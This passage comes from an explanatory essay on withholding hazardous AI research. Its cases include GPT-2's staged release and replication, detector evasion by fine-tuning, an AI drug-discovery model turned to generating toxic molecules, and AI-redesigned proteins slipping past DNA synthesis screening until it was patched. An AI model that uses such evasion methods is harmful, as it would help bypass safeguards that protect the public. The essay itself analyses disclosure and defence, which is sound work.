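This was still far below the 99.9% or more that OpenAI thought a working system would probably need. Suppose one in a hundred posts on a website is machine-written, and the detector classifies 95% of both machine and human posts correctly. In 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, roughly nine in ten flagged posts would be machine-written.

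An adversary can also make detection harder by training the model further. When OpenAI trained it on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detection methods fell from 83–85% to 76%. At Middlebury, an existing detector missed most of the generated extremist texts but rarely flagged human writing. Such a tool may still expose an account that posts often, since even a few flagged posts would be suspicious. OpenAI published its own detector to help research, but acknowledged that it would also help people evade detection.

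The company also watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the February announcement. This looks like a mild case of Bostrom's attention hazard, caused by OpenAI's own warning.

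Forum monitoring could detect amateurs and perhaps moderately skilled spammers, but not governments. Solaiman and colleagues say they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The full model was also unavailable to the public throughout the search. "No strong evidence of misuse" therefore meant that OpenAI had not seen unsophisticated people do much harm with the weaker versions.

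### The students who copied GPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours in the spring of 2019 trying to reproduce the full model. He paid €600 to €800 himself, and a Google research programme gave him free computing time worth far more. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) announced that he would publish his copy on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

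Leahy changed his mind after talking with researchers, including some at OpenAI. They also helped him discover that his copy of GPT-2 was poor. On one standard test of predicting words, where lower is better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his model scored 109. In his *Addendum* (2019), he judged his model less dangerous than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. He still withheld it, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because publishing it would undermine his argument for caution.

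Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He blamed the gap on differences in training setup, some details of which he had to guess because OpenAI's paper left them out. So withholding the training code hindered at least one capable imitator.

OpenAI's withholding did not hinder the next replicators for long. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, published a full-size copy of GPT-2. They adapted the code of Grover, the fake-news generator, changing few of its settings, and rebuilt the training data from Reddit links. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again donated. Their model performed similarly to GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. Like Grover's developers, they argued that many others could build such a model and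 that defenders needed one too.

OpenAI had by then spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size model. Some were openly cautious. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, had decided against releasing the large model, and Grover's developers had at first held back their largest versions. This restraint lasted for months without a formal agreement and ended when one group disagreed, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. The Brown students had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success. A reply might have led to a conversation like the one that changed Leahy's mind, though the students seem to have held their view more firmly than he did.

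By November other groups had released larger models. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Solaiman and colleagues concede that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released a small version, because motivated people could replicate the larger versions.

### How long the restriction lasted

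A public copy appeared about six months after the announcement. That corresponds to a rediscovery rate of about two a year in the break-even calculation above, although one case cannot establish a rate. OpenAI had made the work easier. Both student teams followed its paper, the Brown team used a text-encoding tool that OpenAI had released with the small models, and everyone could tell from the publicity that the project was worth attempting. A laboratory that had said nothing might have kept its lead longer.

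Six months is also much longer than some later developers managed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) compares GPT-2 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI began to release in stages in 2022. The company first let people use the model on its servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later. The full GPT-2 model did not leak, perhaps because so few outsiders had it.

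Cheaper computing eventually removes whatever protection withholding still provides. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) reports that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and that in January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of the same grade in three hours for about $73, almost 600 times less. In 2019, anyone trying to replicate GPT-2 needed a generous sponsor, and Google sponsored both student teams.

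### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

AI researchers usually shared their models, and many objected immediately to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote the day after the announcement that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. Lipton (2019), in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, mocked the coverage, which included a Guardian headline about a "robot apocalypse" and a Wired story about a text generator "too dangerous to make public". OpenAI's announcement had not used Wired's phrase, but people have attributed similar wording to the company ever since.

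Others suspected a commercial motive. OpenAI, until then a non-profit, set up a for-profit division in March 2019, and Synced (2019) quoted a software engineer who thought this explained why the company had withheld the model. The timing gives this some support, but OpenAI released the full model for free eight months later, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to sell it. The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity is harder to settle, because the announcement brought attention that would have come whether or not the company wanted it.

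The restriction also hindered research. For nine months most outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims about the full model, look for its biases or build detectors for its text. Those who wanted access had to negotiate a contract at length. Grover's developers found in tests that a large model was the best detector of its own output, which they took as a reason to release it. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this, because its most accurate detector used RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook's researchers had built to analyse text and that cannot readily generate it. But OpenAI still needed many of GPT-2's outputs to train the detector. It published such outputs in May, which gave others some of what they needed to build detectors without the model.

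Defenders of the decision cared less about GPT-2 than about its successors. If much more dangerous models were coming, AI developers needed to learn how to withhold one, and it would be less risky to practise on a model that could do little damage. OpenAI made this argument itself, and pointed to biotechnology and computer security as fields with long experience of such decisions. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace much of the dispute to disagreement about how soon far more harmful systems will arrive. People who expect them soon have much more reason to develop publication rules early, even if the current system doesn't need them, than people who think they are distant.

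In hindsight, GPT-2 was not very dangerous, as critics had said, and its defenders were right that developers would soon have to make harder decisions of the same kind. But when developers withhold a model as practice for such decisions and the public thinks the danger is real, later warnings may become less believable. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay reconsidering the release by Jack Clark, who worked on it at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. Clark wrote that people can be right about what will happen but are still unlikely to get the timing right, which he saw as a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. He still supported one recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor the progress and effects of AI more systematically.

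### What researchers thought should be shared

The loudest critics may not have been typical of machine-learning researchers. In September and October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full model, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of these researchers, 59% agreed that institutions should practise pre-publication review, described in the survey as serious, informed discussion of the ethical implications of publishing, but only 20% agreed strongly.

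In the same survey, 84% of respondents said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods. Only 22% said the same of the trained model, and support was also weaker for code and training data. OpenAI had divided GPT-2 in roughly the same way, publishing the method and withholding the weights, data and training code.

The survey does not show that most researchers approved of what OpenAI did. On average, respondents wanted authors to be encouraged to share models and code, and a person can oppose requiring everyone to share without accepting fear of misuse as a good excuse for withholding. It is also easier to support a discussion before publication than a decision to withhold. Only 17% of the 3,030 researchers contacted took part, and they were less cited and more likely to work at universities than those who didn't. Still, academics and industry researchers gave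 similar answers on sharing, so the dispute was not simply between universities and companies.

Some of these ideas soon became practice. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began requiring each paper to state its possible effects on society, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting ethics advisers.

### From fake news to mass casualties

Nobody knows whether the delay prevented any harm. Staged release may have given society time to prepare, or GPT-2 may have written too poorly to be useful to propagandists; either would explain the lack of visible misuse equally well. Solaiman and colleagues found that people struggled to get consistently convincing messages from GPT-2 without close supervision. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models became more reliable.

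Whether staged release works also depends on the kind of harm. Disinformation usually works through many small acts, so a developer that releases a weak model can watch for the early ones and hold back the next version. If the danger is a method for making a pathogen or disabling a power grid, the first misuse anyone notices could be the catastrophe. The developer then cannot assume that it is safe to continue because no incidents have occurred, and it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

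Staged release also depends on the weaker version being a fair guide to the stronger one. Each version of GPT-2 was a fair guide to the next, which did the same thing somewhat better. This is less likely to hold when a larger model gains an ability that the smaller one lacks. GPT-2 contradicted itself within a single news story, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws that experts have overlooked. Anthropic would have learned very little about how attackers might use Mythos Preview from a smaller model that could not find such flaws.

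## Toxic molecules and redesigned proteins: dangerous data from AI in chemistry and biology

In 2022 and 2025, two groups of researchers published warnings that AI could help people design dangerous substances. Both withheld the data that would have helped someone do it, and neither could safely rely on a staged release like GPT-2's. One group, at a small drug company, locked its data away and refused all requests for it. The other, led by Microsoft, gave its data to a custodian, a third party that holds sensitive data and decides who can access it.

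### A drug company looks for poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, of Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for medicines for rare diseases. Its software proposes new molecules and rejects those that are probably poisonous. The Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on technologies that might affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. It invited the company to give a talk there on how someone could misuse AI drug discovery. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had never considered the question.

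The researchers set the program to generate toxic molecules and left it to run overnight. In under six hours it produced about 40,000. Some were known chemical weapons, although the training data had not included them. Many others were new, and the software predicted that some of these would be more toxic than the known weapons. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and the researchers did not check whether a chemist could make them.

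Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line and decided not to narrow the list any further. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, agreed with their decision and thought they were obliged to stop once they could show that the threat was possible.

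### Who decided what to leave out

Ekins and Urbina thought about deleting the list and telling nobody. But they had relied heavily on free software and public data, so they assumed that others could do the same or had already done it. They also feared that disclosure would give someone the idea. In the end they described the danger without the specifics, first at the conference, held online in 2021, and then in a short paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Their co-authors were Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of the Spiez Laboratory, who contributed in a personal capacity.

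People besides the authors also edited the paper for safety. According to Ekins in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later talk with the same title as the paper, the Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the text before the authors submitted it. The journal's editor and reviewers, who could see the withheld details, then cut more than the authors had. Urbina was still vague about some points when he spoke to The Verge that month, explaining that "we were told basically to withhold some of the specifics." The process took five months, and then the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the authors.

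The text had passed two outside checks, but neither checker was entirely impartial. The Spiez Laboratory had requested the talk, and a journal can benefit from publishing a striking paper.

The company alone controlled the list of molecules. Urbina encrypted it and kept it on a computer with no internet connection. In March 2022, the researchers briefed officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council by video. As Ekins recalled in Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), the officials first asked whether the information was locked away, and eventually whether they could have it. He refused, as he had refused other scientists. He explained that sharing the list hadn't felt right, that chemists who saw it would try to work out which molecules were easiest to make, and that he didn't want to be responsible for the result. The officials accepted his answer.

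Refusing everyone is simple, and every extra copy of the list increases the risk of a leak. But a government laboratory might have used the list to prepare better detectors or treatments. The officials were probably not looking for new weapons, since the United States had by then destroyed more than 95% of its chemical weapons. Ekins may still have been right to refuse, but he had no written criteria to apply, and another chief executive could as easily have shared the list.

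### Attention, and doubts about the danger

The authors wanted attention and got a lot of it. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for drug companies. The Economist, the Financial Times, the Washington Post and many others covered it. In June, Ekins spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons. He also spoke to the FBI by phone, was invited to a workshop linked to the international chemical weapons watchdog, and heard from companies with business ideas. He later seemed less sure that the publicity had been worthwhile. In his slides, he credits the paper with getting more people to engage with dual-use research, then asks "should it have even happened?"

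Several specialists thought the paper overstated the danger. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Radiolab that she found it "a little bit too alarmist." She compared the list to the ingredients of an elaborate cake that only a top chef with a full kitchen could bake. Past weapons programmes often failed even when modifying substances they already knew. She also thought it premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it would make weapons easier to develop.

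In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) argued that computational chemists had long known they could misuse their tools to design toxic molecules. He added that such software cannot reliably predict whether a substance can be made at a reasonable cost, and that a weapon has to meet many requirements besides toxicity. He also saw little demand for new chemical weapons when the old ones are deadly enough. He feared that frightening headlines would lead to rules that hindered research without making anyone safer. The chemist Jeffrey Kovac similarly told Chemistry World that it was unclear whether even more toxic compounds would make any real difference.

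Urbina partly agreed. He expected some of the predictions to be wrong, said that physically making a molecule was a further barrier, and did not think AI-driven chemical warfare was coming soon. Elana Fertig, a computational biologist then at Johns Hopkins University, thought that software that generated so many candidates so quickly could speed up a weapons programme, even if production remained difficult.

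If production is the main obstacle, the list would mostly have helped people who could make a new chemical weapon but could not design one. There are probably few such people, because a group with the necessary laboratory and chemists can usually find a programmer. Keeping the list secret therefore prevented only a little harm. It also had few drawbacks, since defenders did not need the list to repair anything.

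The decision to publish is harder to defend. Urbina told The Verge that it would be "fairly easy" for someone to replicate the work. The paper revealed the idea, which was the part most useful to someone who had never thought of it, and withheld a list that a competent imitator could largely do without. But it also alerted a field that had paid the problem little attention. Shahar Avin, a risk researcher at Cambridge, was surprised less by the result than by how much it shocked the drug-discovery community, because he thought any company with such data should routinely test how someone could misuse it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, credits the experiment with showing how easily someone can redirect such software, but not with showing that the molecules it proposed were toxic.

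### Ten months of private repairs

Microsoft's researchers had found a problem that defenders could fix. A biologist who wants to make a newly designed protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Many of these companies use software to screen each order for dangerous sequences. This screening is one of the few chances to stop a harmful design before anyone makes it.

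In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used AI tools to redesign a dangerous protein and sent the resulting sequences to four DNA companies to test their screening. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) recounts that nearly all of the sequences passed. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the National Security Council's lead on biosecurity, held up their paper and told them, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

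Horvitz's team followed that advice and borrowed coordinated disclosure from computer security. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to test the screening software and develop patches. They disclosed nothing publicly until companies had widely adopted the patches.

Heise reported in *Study* that the researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening systems. Jacob Beal, who works on one of those systems at RTX BBN Technologies, recalled that it caught almost nothing when he first tried it on 10,000 variants of a toxin. The repaired systems caught almost all of the potentially hazardous sequences. Nobody knows how much danger this improvement removed, because the team made none of the proteins, and some of the designs that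 once passed might have been harmless.

A preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, described the repair effort in December 2024, about 14 months after the discovery. The full study appeared in *Science* in October 2025. During those two years, anyone could have made the same discovery, because the design software was open-source. But fixing the screening software privately was relatively easy, because the team needed to warn only a handful of developers, all of whom could change their own software. The repairs still protect only orders sent to companies with updated software.

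The patches to the four screening systems have lasted so far. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reports a harder test of the patched systems. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved on their first results. On the most demanding inputs that US guidance expects such systems to handle, scores still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the AI tools it tested may be unable to change a protein enough to pass the updated screening while keeping it functional. Wittmann and colleagues nevertheless expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and want developers to build replacements that can predict what a sequence does.

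### How the custodian works

After companies had installed the patches, Horvitz's team still had to decide how much to publish. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The team then submitted a cautious version to *Science*, which rejected it because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, because he had been trying to keep the wrong people from reproducing it.

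*Nature Machine Intelligence* had accepted a comparably vague paper in 2022, but as a comment, which readers do not expect to reproduce. *Science* was considering a full research paper, so to satisfy the journal, the researchers needed a way for other scientists to check the results without giving everyone the data.

Their solution was to give the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation based in Geneva. Researchers applying for access give IBBIS their identity, their affiliation and an account of what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the requests and is supposed to approve only legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

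IBBIS divides the material into three tiers, with low-risk summaries in the lowest, sensitive technical data in the middle and critical software in the highest. The arrangement allows for declassification when the risks subside, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. The leadership of *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

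| | Toxic molecules (2022) | Redesigned proteins (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who influenced the text | Authors, Spiez Laboratory, journal editor and reviewers | Authors, journal, government agencies, biosecurity and policy experts |
| Who holds the withheld data | The company | IBBIS |
| Who can have them | Nobody | Researchers whom the committee approves |
| Basis for each decision | The chief executive's judgement | The applicant's identity, affiliation and purpose, and the tier of the data |
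| When the restriction ends | When the company chooses | When the risks subside |

The custodian's main advantage is that a stranger with a good reason can get the data. A second is that the decision no longer depends on one person's conscience or one company's survival. Without a custodian, somebody would have to decide again what to do with the list if Collaborations Pharmaceuticals closed or Urbina left.

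However, IBBIS is not completely independent of the study. One of its staff, Tessa Alexanian, is an author of both the *Science* paper and the 2026 follow-up, so a critic looking for mistakes in the work must apply to an organisation that shares the credit for it. Microsoft also provided the endowment, although it cannot threaten to stop payments if it dislikes a decision, as it could with an annual grant.

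Declassification may prove harder than the agreement implies. Records of which designs once passed the screening should become less dangerous as companies update their screening software, but the software for producing such designs could become more dangerous if someone combined it with better AI models. The tiers let IBBIS release the records while keeping the software restricted. But people will blame IBBIS if a release goes wrong, while few will notice if it withholds harmless data for ten years too long. A fixed date for reviewing each tier would counteract that bias towards secrecy.

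### New access schemes in 2026

The scheme was designed for one paper, but IBBIS has already taken on more material. When Wittmann and colleagues published their follow-up in July, they withheld its supplementary data as a potential information hazard and directed readers to apply to IBBIS for access.

Others have proposed or introduced similar controls for AI tools and the data used to train them. In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which proposes tiers based on how risky a tool is, with criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user and methods for checking. NTI argues that managed access also makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool, which is difficult once they have downloaded their own copy.

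The policy article *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield et al., *Science*, February 2026) proposes "Biosecurity Data Levels", which would sort data on pathogens by how much they are likely to contribute to dangerous abilities in AI models, with stricter controls at each higher level. Under the proposal, which focuses on a narrow range of new data about viruses, governments would regularly reassess the restrictions. NTI's Jaime Yassif also favours tiers for data, but considers it an open question whether controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a much broader range. Broader controls would leave less public data that developers could use to train dangerous models, but if they are too broad, thousands of ordinary biologists will have to apply for permission.

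In 2022, Urbina suggested that chemists copy how OpenAI controlled access to its language model GPT-3, which people could use only through the company's servers and only while the company allowed it. OpenAI now has a special access tier for biology, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Organisations provide information about themselves and their planned uses, and those that pass the company's vetting can use its main models for legitimate work in the life sciences. Unlike IBBIS, OpenAI is judging applications to use its own product, so it has a commercial reason to approve them, though doing so could also harm its reputation.

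### Fairness, delay and replication

All of these schemes favour people at recognised institutions. OpenAI vets organisations, and IBBIS asks for an affiliation. A university researcher in a rich country can easily supply one, but an independent researcher may have none, and a reviewer may not know how to check a small laboratory in a country with few biosecurity experts. Clear criteria for legitimacy, like those NTI proposes, should help if they do not simply reward prestige. Custodians could also publish how many people apply from each country and how many they refuse, which would help outsiders judge the committee's decisions while revealing little about the data.

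Scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on the AI platform of Biohub, a research organisation, apply through a form called *Request for Research Access*, and a review may take up to 30 days. A month is tolerable for most research but too long in the first weeks of an epidemic. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (March 2026), a writer at the University of Virginia who admired Bloomfield's proposal asked how it would have worked in early 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues had already acknowledged the tension between tiered controls and the need to share data quickly in an outbreak. One remedy would be to approve public health laboratories in advance.

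Anyone can test the general claim of the 2022 paper by repeating the experiment, though the researchers would prefer that people didn't. However, nobody outside the company can examine the 40,000 molecules to see how many are chemically plausible, and the dispute over whether the paper exaggerated depends partly on that question. An approved scientist can obtain the protein study's data and code and check the results, but the promise of non-disclosure may limit what that scientist can publish. If the replication fails, readers may learn that someone disagrees with Wittmann and colleagues without being able to see why. IBBIS could reduce this problem by letting its committee review such criticisms and publicly confirm whether the restricted data support them.

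A custodian can also protect only what researchers choose to hand over. Horvitz's team knew it had found something dangerous, and had a company that could pay for permanent storage. Ekins and Urbina had worked with toxicity data for years before a conference invitation made them think about misuse. Many institutions have no systematic way to decide whether biological information is hazardous, so in October 2025 RAND, a US research organisation, published a working paper with a tiered test to help scientists, funders and research managers recognise such information before they release it.

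## How organisations decide what to keep secret: MIRI, Conjecture, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Ekins and Urbina had already made their list of toxic molecules when they had to decide what to withhold. Some AI organisations have set rules in advance for what their staff may publish. MIRI and Conjecture, both small, explained theirs publicly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have much more to sell, and outsiders know much less about how they decide what to publish.

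MIRI and Conjecture mainly feared that their research would help others build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. Those others could be well-meaning engineers at a rival laboratory rather than criminals, so it is hard to separate this safety concern from ordinary competition.

### MIRI: secret unless someone decides otherwise

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was one of the first groups to study alignment, the problem of making advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend. In MIRI's *2018 update*, its director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. MIRI had previously checked some individual results for danger before publishing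 them, but withholding had not been the default.

Soares argued that nobody could predict whether a better theory of alignment would also make AI more powerful. He said MIRI's ideas might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower bounds instead of a single number. It makes computations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Or they might be like probability theory, which cannot recognise a picture of a cat but was central to the discovery of the machine-learning methods that can. In that case the consequences might take five or ten years to appear, so he favoured long delays.

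Several of Soares's other reasons for secrecy had little to do with danger, although MIRI was a non-profit with no product to protect. Its researchers said they thought more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everybody knew the ideas would not be shared. Secrecy would also save them the time of explaining half-formed ideas, which Soares thought were of little use to outsiders. He compared these ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

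Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, judge their abilities, attract donors and get useful criticism. He also expected other alignment researchers to lose the benefit of MIRI's insights, and perhaps waste time rediscovering them. MIRI could accept these drawbacks in 2018 partly because it had more money than before. It still managed to recruit, at least at first. Its *2018 in review* (May 2019) reported that MIRI had hired three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and expected to hire more.

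The announcement did not specify who would decide on releases, how a researcher could appeal, or when MIRI would reconsider old secrets. Outsiders learned only the general themes of the new work. For example, MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, and wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell.

By the end of 2020, MIRI had concluded that this research was progressing too slowly, and it began to move away from the work. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over technical research. Outsiders cannot tell how much the secrecy contributed to the failure. The problem may have been too hard, but outside critics might have noticed a dead end sooner. Other researchers also cannot learn from a failed attempt they cannot read about.

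### Conjecture: written lists of who may know

Connor Leahy, who as a student had withheld his copy of GPT-2, later co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company in London. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is far more detailed than MIRI's announcement. It covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A faster way of training neural networks is an obvious example. Staff also had to hide that Conjecture was using, or even interested in, a published technique for this purpose, because that could draw attention to the technique.

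Every project has one of three levels:

- secret, which only named individuals may know about;
- private, which particular groups may know about, such as Conjecture's staff or another laboratory;
- public, which staff may discuss with anyone.

At Conjecture, each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely. An "infohazard coordinator" has access to everything. Leahy, the chief executive, held this position. The version of Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) on the company's website lists his successors by job title.

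Under Conjecture's policy, anyone can ask the coordinator to make a new project secret, and he has to agree unless he can show that the matter is too complicated to accept immediately. But the coordinator and every project member must agree before a secret project becomes private. Before it becomes public, every member must agree again and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. When Conjecture published the policy, it was still looking for these outsiders and named four alignment researchers as possibilities.

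These rules are a good defence against the unilateralist's curse, since no single enthusiast can publish alone. But requiring everyone's consent also makes harmless work likely to stay secret, because one member's mistaken refusal can block publication before any outsider has voted.

Conjecture justified the small groups with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 21%. Dividing the same 30 people into six projects of five leaves that chance unchanged, but each project then has a 77% chance of staying secret, and a person who talks reveals one project instead of all six.

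Anyone, including a senior manager, who leaks deliberately loses their job. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate and must explain his decision to the people who share the secret. If he is under suspicion, the next person in line decides, and the company may bring in outside reviewers. People who report honest mistakes quickly can expect leniency.

Conjecture also considered how secrecy would affect its employees emotionally. Most were young immigrants whose friends were mainly their colleagues, and they socialised largely by talking about their work. The company worried that isolated or stressed people would be more likely to reveal secrets. It considered, but did not promise, giving everyone at least one project they could discuss and adding a trusted confidant to secret projects who would know only the outlines.

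The policy is clearer about procedure than about what is dangerous. It gives five examples of hazardous information but leaves harder cases to the judgement of the project leader and the coordinator. It also gives the chief executive a view of the company that nobody else has. If he approved a reckless project, most of his colleagues might not know about it and so could not object. The rules were public, but outsiders could not see how often the company used them. In 2023, some alignment researchers complained that they could not assess Conjecture's main research plan because the company had withheld the details.

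Conjecture had hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, which would let their researchers talk to one another more freely. Its *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reported that many had praised the policy, but none had publicly committed to a similar one, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) expected that most AI companies had comparable policies but did not publish them. Both could be right, since Conjecture might not have heard about a private policy.

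Leahy led Conjecture until 2026, according to Wikipedia's article on him, and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that tries to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. Like MIRI's leaders, he moved from secret research to public advocacy.

### OpenAI stops describing its models

With GPT-2, OpenAI had published the model's size and general method while withholding the full version. In March 2023 it did almost the opposite with GPT-4, letting paying customers use the model but withholding most technical details. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* omitted the model's architecture and size, the hardware and computing power behind it, how its training data was constructed, and its training method. The company cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

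OpenAI itself decided what to withhold. It did not explain which details it withheld for safety and which for business reasons, and set no date for reconsidering them. It planned to give more details to third parties who could advise on how to weigh both concerns against the scientific value of openness, but did not name those parties. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

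The safety reason may have been sincere. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI said it feared that GPT-4 would intensify a race in which companies lowered their safety standards. It had hired forecasters, who predicted that a later launch and quieter publicity would reduce this danger. But keeping rivals from learning how the model works benefits a company that wants to win such a race as well as one that fears it.

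In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues argue that withholding methods can serve both safety and the leading companies' competitive advantage. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build AGI are careful, they write, the least careful 10% may be the most likely to deploy a powerful model. Publishing methods helps those groups catch up, while withholding them can widen the leaders' advantage and give them more time for safety research. They acknowledge that this works only if the leaders are relatively responsible, but every leading company is likely to think that it is.

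They also point out that a developer can publish a secret later but cannot take back what it has published. This is a good reason for caution when the danger is unclear, but such caution helps the public only if the developer eventually reviews its decision. By the end of 2024, other companies had released open-weight models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and had published their sizes and designs. By then, knowing GPT-4's size could have helped almost nobody build anything dangerous. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 to review its omissions every year, it would have had to find a new reason for them or publish the details.

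### Google DeepMind delays its papers

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had long published more of its research than most companies, and some of it was very useful to competitors. DeepMind's 2022 paper on Chinchilla, a language model, showed how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Wasil and colleagues think the paper may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.

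In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic now had to wait six months, and authors had to persuade several staff members that a paper deserved publication. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing Google's 2017 paper on the transformer today. Nearly all current language models, including those of Google's competitors, are based on that design.

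An employee also told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. The employee said it had blocked another paper, which revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the papers.

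| | Who decides | Test | Appeal | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Not specified | Expected benefit to safety | None published | General themes of the research |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Project members and the coordinator, with outsiders before publication | Whether it could speed up AGI | Coordinator settles disputes | The rules, but not the secret projects |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2023 | The company | None published | None published | The kinds of detail omitted |
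| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Several members of staff | Reportedly, strategic value to the company | Not known | What employees told a newspaper |

### Evidence of a company's motives

A company's stated reason for secrecy is weak evidence of its motives, because fear of misuse sounds better than fear of competition. Its behaviour is better evidence, particularly whom it tells, how long it stays silent and what else it withholds.

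A company that is worried about misuse can still share the details with a regulator or with external reviewers who agree to keep them confidential. If it refuses, it probably has something else to protect, unless it has good reason to fear a leak. Willingness to share is weaker evidence of motive, because a company with an ordinary trade secret may also be happy to show it to an official who cannot use it to build a competing product. The European Union's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to document details such as the architecture and number of parameters, and to give them to the Commission's AI Office on request, so complying reveals nothing about a developer's motives.

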